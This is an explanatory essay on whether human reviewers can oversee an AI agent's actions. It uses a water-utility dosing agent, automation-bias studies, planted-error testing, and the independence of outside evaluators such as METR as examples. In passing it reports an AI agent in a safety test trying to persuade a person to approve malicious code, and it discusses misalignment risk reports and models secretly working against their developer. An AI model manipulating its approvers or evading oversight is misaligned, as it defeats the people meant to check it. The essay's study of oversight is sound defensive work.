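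But a jury works under conditions that the clerk does not have. Jurors typically spend days on one case and discuss the verdict together. Lawyers on each side have a strong incentive to expose weaknesses in the other's evidence. If the case depends on a technical matter, expert witnesses explain it and are cross-examined. Jurors often decide questions that people can answer from ordinary experience, such as whether a witness is believable. If the water company gave 12 residents a week with two opposing chemists, they might well reach a sensible decision about a dose. This would be a sound way to set the company's general dosing policy, but no company could do it for each of 500 changes a year.

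### A name on the record

The remaining objection is that people take more care when they have to sign, and there is some evidence for this. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that people who expected to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, or for their overall performance, made fewer errors from relying too much on an automated aid, so a company that cannot identify who approved an action has probably made carelessness easier.

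Robo-signing shows how badly accountability can fail as a safeguard. The signers were signing sworn statements, and a false one could amount to perjury, yet they signed hundreds a day. Accountability can persuade people to use the knowledge they have, and the laboratory participants could check the aid against other instruments. The clerk has nothing comparable. A clerk who fears blame and cannot judge a dose can refuse everything, which makes the review useless, or refer every doubtful proposal to a chemist, which would make the customers safer only because the chemist would then be doing the review.

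## What makes a reviewer competent, and how to test it

The night clerk can refer a doubtful dosing change to a chemist, but this protects customers only if the chemist can tell a dangerous change from a sound one. Training and experience make that more likely but do not guarantee it. In experiments, doctors and teachers often accepted wrong advice from a machine on questions they could have answered correctly without it. A company that relies on an expert therefore has to define what the expert must be able to do and check that this particular expert can do it.

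### Three parts of competence

A competent reviewer knows the subject, knows how this AI system fails, and has both the evidence and the time to use it.

Suppose the water company's agent proposes to cut the chlorine dose by 20%. Disinfection depends roughly on chlorine concentration multiplied by contact time, and chlorine works more slowly in the cold. A chemist who knows this will ask about the river's temperature and how long the water will stay in the tank tonight, questions the clerk would not know to ask. If a pump repair has also shortened the contact time by 25%, the two changes together leave 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, of the original protection.

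A reviewer may need to understand the agent as well as the chemistry. The agent may have reasoned soundly from a wrong number because its chlorine sensor has drifted and now reads too high. A chemist who assumes that the agent checks its sensors against laboratory samples will probably approve the cut, while one who knows that it doesn't will look up the sensor's last calibration.

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes the same kind of failure in a medical test case. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease of the nerve-muscle connection. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a muscle test result that the physicians had never received. The researchers had planted the error. A physician who knows that language models sometimes invent evidence has a reason to check whether the test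 exists.

Even a chemist with both kinds of knowledge isn't a competent reviewer without the river readings and enough time to read them. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, 500 proposals a year take about 167 hours, which one person can manage. At 40 proposals a day, the checks would take more than 13 hours a day. Software teams already face this problem. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, security chief at the financial technology company Infineo, says the company's coding agents can produce dozens of changes a day for people to approve. He expects that people will eventually approve them in bulk just to clear the queue.

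### Competent for which decision?

The water company's agent might propose in one night to lower the chlorine dose, send water through an older main while a crew repairs a pump, and raise the level at which a cloudiness alarm sounds. The chemist in the safety office may be excellent at judging the dose but poor at judging whether the old main can take the pressure. Reviewing the alarm change requires someone who knows how the control system behaves when a sensor fails. The decisions also affect one another, since the new route changes the contact time and therefore the right dose.

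Competence is therefore specific to a person and a kind of decision. A senior chemist may have spent ten years on groundwater and never treated a river in flood. The company can reasonably use job titles to decide whom to test, but a title can't replace the test.

The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons sets a standard for competence. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon or certain critical components, and each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task at hand. A guard who can see everything but doesn't understand the procedure does not count as the second person, and neither does a technician who understands only a different procedure. The military screens people for reliability separately, so the rule does not assume that a trustworthy person is competent.

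For an AI agent, the rule would mean that people may approve a kind of action only if they could recognise a wrong version of it. This is a good definition of competence, but it is harder to meet at a waterworks than at a nuclear plant. Nuclear crews follow written procedures, so a wrong step is usually a departure from the checklist. At a waterworks, no checklist specifies the right dose for the river's condition on a given night, and the agent is useful partly because it proposes actions that people hadn't thought of.

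The rule also requires a second person, which helps less than it seems to. Two reviewers who each stop 80% of harmful proposals would together stop 96% if their misses were unrelated. But if both see the agent's confident recommendation first, they are likely to miss many of the same proposals.

### What experience buys

The best-known measurement of how experience protects against wrong advice comes from mammography. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

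| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate an image correctly, but they still got most of those images wrong. The middle group did little better than the least experienced, so several years in a job may be a poor sign that someone can resist bad advice.

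When the suggestions were right (middle column), the three groups scored within three percentage points of each other. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong, as at the water company, and readers behaved as they did here, the overall scores would be about 78% for the least experienced and 82% for the most. A manager looking at everyday results could easily conclude that experience hardly mattered.

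The experiment was limited because the advice was simulated, no patient's health was at risk, and three in ten suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a product. The frequent errors might have made the readers more suspicious than they would be at work, or the ten correct suggestions at the start might have made them less suspicious.

Experts fared better in a later study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as completely normal without the AI, but only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune, but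 inexperienced readers were the most affected, as in the mammogram experiment.

Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians diagnose torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans, once with AI assistance and once without. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes the study's much-cited finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with the AI. That is a share of those errors, not of all the scans or of the AI's wrong suggestions. The AI improved the clinicians' diagnoses overall, and when a system removes many of the errors people make on their own, the errors it causes become a larger share of those that remain. Clinicians at every level of expertise made errors due to automation bias.

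Experts also differ from novices in how readily they disagree with an AI, but disagreeing more often doesn't necessarily show more skill. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. When the two differed, professors accepted the AI's answer in 50 of 76 cases (66%), compared with about 80% for junior residents and 84% for senior ones. Across all the clinicians, the AI's advice led to 384 corrections and 46 new errors. Choosing reviewers by how often they overruled the AI would have favored the professors, who were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they did so.

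### An error in plain view

In the medical studies, a reader might fail because the image is hard. The economists Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed that explanation in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by giving 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked as correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was lenient. The researchers randomly varied whether they told teachers that the suggested grade came from a colleague or an AI system, and asked what grade they would give.

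A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair grade. When the grade was harsh, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the fair grade on average if they thought a colleague had given it, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and county, the researchers found a difference of 0.3 points, or 22% of the average gap among teachers who thought a colleague had done the grading. When the grade was lenient, it made no detectable difference whether teachers thought a colleague or an AI had given it.

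The size of the gap under both labels is at least as striking as the effect of the AI label, which attracted most of the attention. The teachers had the subject knowledge and could have calculated the fair grade by counting, yet on average they left about half of the harsh error in place and more than half of the lenient one. Some of this may have been deliberate, since teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties and home life into account. A teacher who gives 4 to a weak student has therefore not necessarily missed anything. Such habits can't explain the effect of the label, though, because the researchers assigned it at random.

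Teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree and those who rated themselves highly on technology clearly deferred to the harsh AI grade. The effect was small or absent among teachers who were older, had less education or were less confident with technology. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the ranking is tentative, but it is still a reason to be wary of choosing reviewers by their degrees and their ease with computers.

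Harshness helped the AI, and Goulas and colleagues found that teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically accounted for about 73% of this effect. Teachers gave those ratings after grading, so the ratings may partly be justifications. The study was also a survey in which the reward was a charity donation of half a euro and no real student's grade was at stake.

A reviewer can also recognise an error and then act as if they hadn't. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on breast images with misleading AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where a resident gave the correct BI-RADS category, the resident still chose the treatment plan that fitted the AI's wrong estimate. Nobody was pressing the residents to agree with the AI, so the stop rate can be lower than the catch rate even without a conflict of interest.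 A test that only asks reviewers what they see will miss this difference.

### When the system gets worse

An agent that worked well for a year may start to fail after a software update or a change in the river. Schlicker and colleagues tested whether experts would notice such a decline, in a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers reduced from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

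The 58% is less damning than it looks, because the AI was always wrong in the final block and physicians had to reject its advice to answer correctly. They did so more often than not, but most did not conclude that the AI had deteriorated. Only 12.5% said so without prompting, and a direct question from the researchers raised this to 37.5%. At the water company, a chemist might refuse several odd proposals in a week without telling anyone that the agent had broken. Someone who looks at all the refusals together is better placed to notice, so a company should not rely on the person handling each case to detect the problem.

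The trial also tested the popular remedy of making reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. This did not improve accuracy. In the final block, physicians who did this scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers call their evidence initial. The trial covered one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly.

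Other evidence on the remedy is mixed. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which physicians became more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. In a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, 70 physicians who worked through written cases scored 82% when they gave their opinion first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that chance could explain. Bihorac notes that, in the same trial, the AI's answer contained all three of the physician's possible diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI was given them before answering, but in only 3% when it went first.

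Recording their own view first takes reviewers little effort and may well help in some settings. But the company should hide that view from the agent, or any agreement from the agent will partly reflect what the reviewer wrote. The company also should not assume that recording a view first makes an expert reliable.

### Teaching reviewers how the system fails

Since subject knowledge is not enough, experts could also be taught about AI errors, but such training did not fully protect physicians in one trial. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial that included the invented muscle test, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, part of it on evaluating AI answers. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult the AI or ignore it. For half of the physicians, three of the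 six AI suggestions contained planted errors. These physicians averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only accurate advice. Because every participant had taken the course, we can't tell from this trial whether they would have done worse without it.

Warning people that an AI can err seems to help a little. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. But both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI erred, so the warning may have made people readier to report errors without making them much better at judging the system. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the economists behind the teacher study, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that reviewers need to see specifically how and when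 their judgement is likely to go wrong.

Learning from results on the job is not a dependable substitute. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into strong and weak responders to a medicine. Both groups responded equally, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the outcomes. A chemist at the water company, who rarely finds out how a dose turned out, would have even less evidence to learn from.

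Showing reviewers the machine's reasons has also helped little. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy to 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level, and showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss. For a chemist reviewing a dosing change, the raw river readings are probably more useful than the agent's explanation for the dose.

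### Reviewers who overruled the machine

Good evidence also shows experts correcting a faulty system during real work. Child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate, with the help of a statistical tool that gives each report a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. This held even where overruling the tool required a supervisor's approval.

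The workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence independent of the score. They also handled such calls every day and made the initial judgement themselves. All three parts of competence were therefore at least partly in place. The study does not show that they caught every wrong score, and it concerned an advisory tool rather than an agent pursuing a goal.

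Specialists working in their own field can be similarly sceptical. In a 2025 study, 223 dermatologists who classified skin images relied mainly on their own judgement. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts that result with its own pilot study, in which participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones. The tasks differed too much for a fair comparison of the two professions, but the dermatologists' behaviour suggests that deference is not inevitable.

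TechTarget reported one case in which an AI agent, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, tried and failed to persuade a person to approve malicious code.

### Testing with planted cases

Experts range from those who miss most of a machine's errors to those who correct many of them, and an employer can't tell from a certificate where a given chemist falls. A law may require trained reviewers, and Bauer observes that an outsider can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but that this is a poor proxy for whether the person can overrule the system when it is wrong. Neely recommends testing reviewers directly by putting known errors among the real cases and counting how many they catch.

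Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. At the water company, a planted test would be a harmful dosing proposal that looks like the agent's usual work. The pumps must be unable to carry it out even if the reviewer approves it, just as the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 Claude Code testers could not run.

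The number of tests determines how much a company can conclude. If a reviewer misses a share m of harmful proposals, and each test is independent of the others, the chance of no misses in n tests is

(1 − m)^n.

Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. That rate is about m = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 tests without a miss, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer's miss rate is below about 10%. A reviewer who misses one in ten would have only a 4% chance of passing all 30 tests.

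A reviewer who catches all ten planted cases in a test could still have a miss rate as high as about 26%. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 planted cases, all caught. The water company needs roughly that rate for a 90% chance of a year with no harmful change, and at 30 planted cases a year, the testing would take a decade. For the gravest actions, testing can therefore expose a bad reviewer fairly quickly but can't establish that a good reviewer's miss rate is low enough.

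Requiring a perfect record also rejects many capable reviewers. A reviewer who stops 95% of harmful proposals has only a 21% chance of completing 30 tests without a miss. One miss in 30 raises the upper limit on the miss rate from about 10% to about 15%. The higher limit may be acceptable for a moderately dangerous action, so a company should decide before the test how many misses it will allow.

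The arithmetic holds only if the planted cases resemble the real dangers. Catching thirty versions of an obviously low dose would show only that the chemist notices such doses. The cases should include a drifting sensor, a changed route through the pipes, and a dose that is safe in July but not in January. Past accidents and near misses are good sources for them. A test can't cover a failure that nobody has imagined, and passing a test on dosing doesn't show that a reviewer can judge alarms.

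Planted cases also affect the performance they measure. Adding 30 of them to the year's 500 proposals raises the harmful share from 2% to 7.5%, and people are probably more alert when bad proposals are more common. If the company runs the tests all year, the extra alertness also helps the reviewer catch real harmful proposals. If it runs them for only one month, the result will overstate how well the reviewer performs during the rest of the year.

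To interpret the score, the company also needs a record of how the reviewer treats proposals that other experts have confirmed as sound, since someone who refuses everything passes every planted test. It also needs the reviewer's reason for each decision. A chemist who refuses a planted dose because "the format looks odd" hasn't noticed the error in it. One who writes "contact time too short" and approves the dose anyway has noticed the error but not acted on it, which more chemistry training won't fix.

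Afterwards, the company should explain each planted case to the reviewer, because ordinary approvals don't provide this feedback. The explanation should state the error outright, since the physicians struggled to learn from outcomes. Reviewers should also know in advance that they will be tested, but not when. Otherwise the first test they discover may look like a trap, and they will have reason to resent the next.

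### Skills that fade

A test result also goes out of date, because reviewers get less practice as the agent improves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent to oversee a system by practising the work it has taken over. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

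The example is hypothetical, but there is some evidence from hospitals. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

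Skills also fade for reasons other than AI. *Chest auscultation*, a review of listening to the heart and lungs, notes that doctors were getting worse at it before smart stethoscopes arrived. A greater concern in the review is that new doctors may never learn the skill at all. The review also suggests that the technology could help if clinicians who can already interpret the sounds compare their own reading with the machine's.

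The World Economic Forum recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots do when they fly without the autopilot. This makes sense for people who already have the skill, but learners may gain less from unaided practice. Bihorac describes a study of Chinese medical students who practised on hard cases and, a week after losing access to any AI, tried one difficult case alone. Of those whose AI had only asked them to explain their reasoning, 24.6% made the right diagnosis, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask it for answers and 9% of those who had practised with no AI. One case is too little evidence to base a training programme on, but the result suggests that a junior chemist would learn more from a tutor's questions than from practising on the pumps unaided.

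The senior chemist could set the dose without the agent on some shifts. But if the agent is usually better at it, customers would be worse off on those shifts. The company can avoid this by using recorded data from a day last winter. It can hide the agent's proposed dose, ask the chemist to choose one, and compare that choice with what the laboratory later found.

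## Independence from the developer

The vendor's engineer, who helped build the water company's dosing agent, understands the dosing model better than anyone at the water company and might do very well on planted test cases, especially if the vendor wrote them. But the engineer may be under pressure to approve, may make the same mistakes as the agent, and may see only the information the vendor chose to display.

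### Pressure, outlook and information

The vendor wants its agent to look reliable, and each refusal is slight evidence that it isn't. An engineer who often refuses proposals makes work for colleagues and gives the customer a reason to cancel the contract, while one who approves a slightly low dose will probably never hear about it. This pressure mainly lowers the stop rate, and it can affect even an honest engineer because it matters most in cases where a reasonable person could decide either way.

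An engineer who has left the vendor and sold its shares no longer faces this pressure but still thinks like the people who built the agent. Suppose the design team assumed that the tank where chlorine disinfects the water is always full. The agent calculates its doses on that assumption, and the former engineer checks them the same way. Both miss the danger when the tank is half empty, and checking the arithmetic more carefully would not reveal it. This is a shared blind spot, an error that the reviewer overlooks for the same reason as the agent or its developer.

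The chemist in the safety office has no tie to the vendor and had no part in the design, but the vendor's software controls which readings appear on the chemist's screen. Its designers probably chose the readings that the dosing model uses because they seemed relevant, so the tank level is missing. The chemist would have known what a half-empty tank meant but never learns that the tank is half empty.

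Independence from the developer requires more than a separate employer. A consultant hired by the developer may bring a fresh outlook but still hope to be hired again. Even a regulator's inspector with no financial stake may depend entirely on the developer's data.

### A shared blind spot in numbers

Let b be the share of harmful proposals whose error a reviewer cannot see because of a shared assumption, and let c be the share of the remaining harmful proposals that the reviewer recognises. Then

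catch rate = (1 − b) × c.

Suppose the developer's expert shares the blind spot behind half of the agent's errors (b = 0.5) and catches 80% of the rest (c = 0.8). The expert then catches 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of all the errors. An outsider with less skill (c = 0.6) but few shared assumptions (b = 0.1) catches 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured b for people who review AI agents.

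If the outsider's numbers stay the same, the developer's expert does better whenever b is below 32.5%. If the expert's numbers stay the same instead, the outsider does worse once c falls below about 44%, so a poorly qualified outsider is no improvement. When b is 50%, however, training can't bring the expert up to the outsider's level, because even catching every visible error gives a catch rate of only 50%.

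The calculation also bears on whom to add as a second reviewer. Suppose that two people review each of the water company's 10 harmful proposals, and that their misses are unrelated except for the blind spots:

| Reviewers | Harmful proposals caught (of 10, illustrative) |
|---|---|
| One developer's expert | 4.0 |
| Two developer's experts with the same blind spot | 4.8 |
| One outsider | 5.4 |
| One developer's expert and one outsider | 7.0 to 7.5 |
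| Two outsiders with the same blind spot | 7.6 |

The mixed pair's result depends on how much the two reviewers' blind spots overlap. A second expert from the developer adds less than one catch a year, while an outsider adds at least three.

A company could estimate b by having people who never worked for the vendor write some of the planted cases. If the engineer catches 80% of the vendor's own cases but 40% of those drawn from accident records, the engineer may have a blind spot, or the accident cases may be harder. Outsiders should take the same test to help distinguish between these explanations.

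Reviewers from outside the developer can still share its blind spots. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would predict. The participants were writing programs, not reviewing them, but the result is a reason not to assume that two people will rarely make the same mistakes just because they have never met. Chemists who learned from the same textbooks, for example, may well overlook the same things.

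### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer. Boeing has held a broad authorisation to do this checking since 2009. Selected employees, whom Boeing pays and manages, examine designs and test results and decide on the FAA's behalf whether they meet the rules.

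The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings triggered it repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The US House transportation committee found evidence of pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Its 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

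The committee also found that Boeing had kept information from the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed a response within about four seconds. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew of the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the conditions in which MCAS could operate.

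Boeing and the FAA also made much the same assumption, that pilots would respond to a failure in a calm cockpit. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS without reproducing the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would react promptly and correctly. Moving every decision from Boeing to the FAA would have removed the career pressure but not this shared assumption.

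Congress kept delegation but reformed it in December 2020. The new law required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, prohibited managers from interfering with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. It also restricted the delegation of decisions on new and critical design features. In 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's changes had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for interference and retaliation.

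The arrangement still exists in 2026, because the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. In 2019 the FAA took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors working alternate weeks. Signing off a single aircraft is much closer to approving an agent's action than certifying a design is. Alternating weeks also lets the FAA compare the two groups' results, and someone should investigate if Boeing's inspectors find far fewer faults than the FAA's.

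There is a reasonable case for delegating review to developers. American air travel became very safe while manufacturers' employees did much of the checking, and Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself. The 737 MAX shows that failures by a developer's reviewers can go uncorrected when the developer also controls what the regulator learns, though it doesn't prove that such reviewers are useless.

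### "Effective challenge" in banks

US bank regulators faced a similar problem with the statistical models that banks use to price loans and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that asked banks to subject these models to "effective challenge", meaning critical examination by objective, well-informed people who can get the models changed. The regulators held that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives if they are separate from the model's builders and their pay doesn't reward approval. They have influence if they hold enough authority and standing for managers to act on their findings. Influence in this sense roughly matches the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require.

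A bank can have a review department and still lack effective challenge. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives. An employee of the trading unit had built the model, which roughly halved the reported risk. The bank's investigation found that its model reviewers had been under pressure to finish quickly and had not tested the model rigorously. One spreadsheet divided by a sum where it should have divided by an average, which made the portfolio look less volatile. The bank lost more than $6 billion on the trades. The faulty model was only one cause, but a reviewer with time and access to the spreadsheet could have found the error.

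In April 2026, the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a revised version that excludes generative and agentic AI. The original is still a good description of what a reviewer needs. It also allowed model developers to do some of the testing themselves, as long as an independent party critically reviewed their work.

### Outside reviews of AI developers

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders examine their safety claims. These reviewers assess whole systems and the companies' arguments about risk. They don't approve or refuse single actions, so their work is only indirect evidence about reviewers who do, such as one at a water company. Their work is most informative about how much an outsider can learn when the developer controls the information.

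METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published two kinds of review in autumn 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals Anthropic did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

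The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. This difference matters because the models are becoming more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

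METR's November reviews drew on much greater access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for such acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic may have reached that conclusion without METR's help.

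These reviews also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it knew. The public report said AI had sped up work by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but it gave readers a more reassuring picture than the company had. An agent's summary of a dosing change can mislead a chemist in the same way.

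Access can also improve a developer's argument before anyone relies on it. METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report and then an updated review, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines described in the update.

### Who may redact, delay or refuse

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff lasting access to its offices and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as employee-like and lists expertise and independence among an evaluator's requirements. Under Anthropic's definition, an independent evaluator cannot own shares in the company under review. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

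OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, with four AI safety organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe more of the terms, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's rules on publication.

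| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and records | Four months, for six people, within an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive material | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
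| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI vouches for it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| Can the assessor disclose that limits affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings. The company's managers can't stop the assessors from reporting to that committee, though it is still part of the organisation under review.

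The limits on talking to employees may matter more than the redactions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must bring OpenAI in before talking substantively with any employee the company has not pre-approved. None of the assessors can read employees' internal messages to one another. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An assessor who doesn't know that a worrying test exists can't request the result. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for such work and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

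Redaction withholds evidence from the public, though not from the assessor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the gaps, but the public has to take its judgement largely on trust, which makes METR's own independence more important.

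Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The point about authority is right, and it distinguishes METR from the bank supervisors to whom Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators. The effect of the social ties is harder to assess. METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome at Anthropic, which is some evidence against deference. But friends who have discussed the same risks for years may share blind spots, and even a critical report would miss problems that its writers didn't think to look for.

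Money could compromise some of the other assessors more directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, although it has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

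### What outsiders found in DeepMind's safety case

A fresh outlook can be useful even without special access. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developer. To do so, the model would need both situational awareness (roughly, knowing what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and tests suggested that it lacked at least one.

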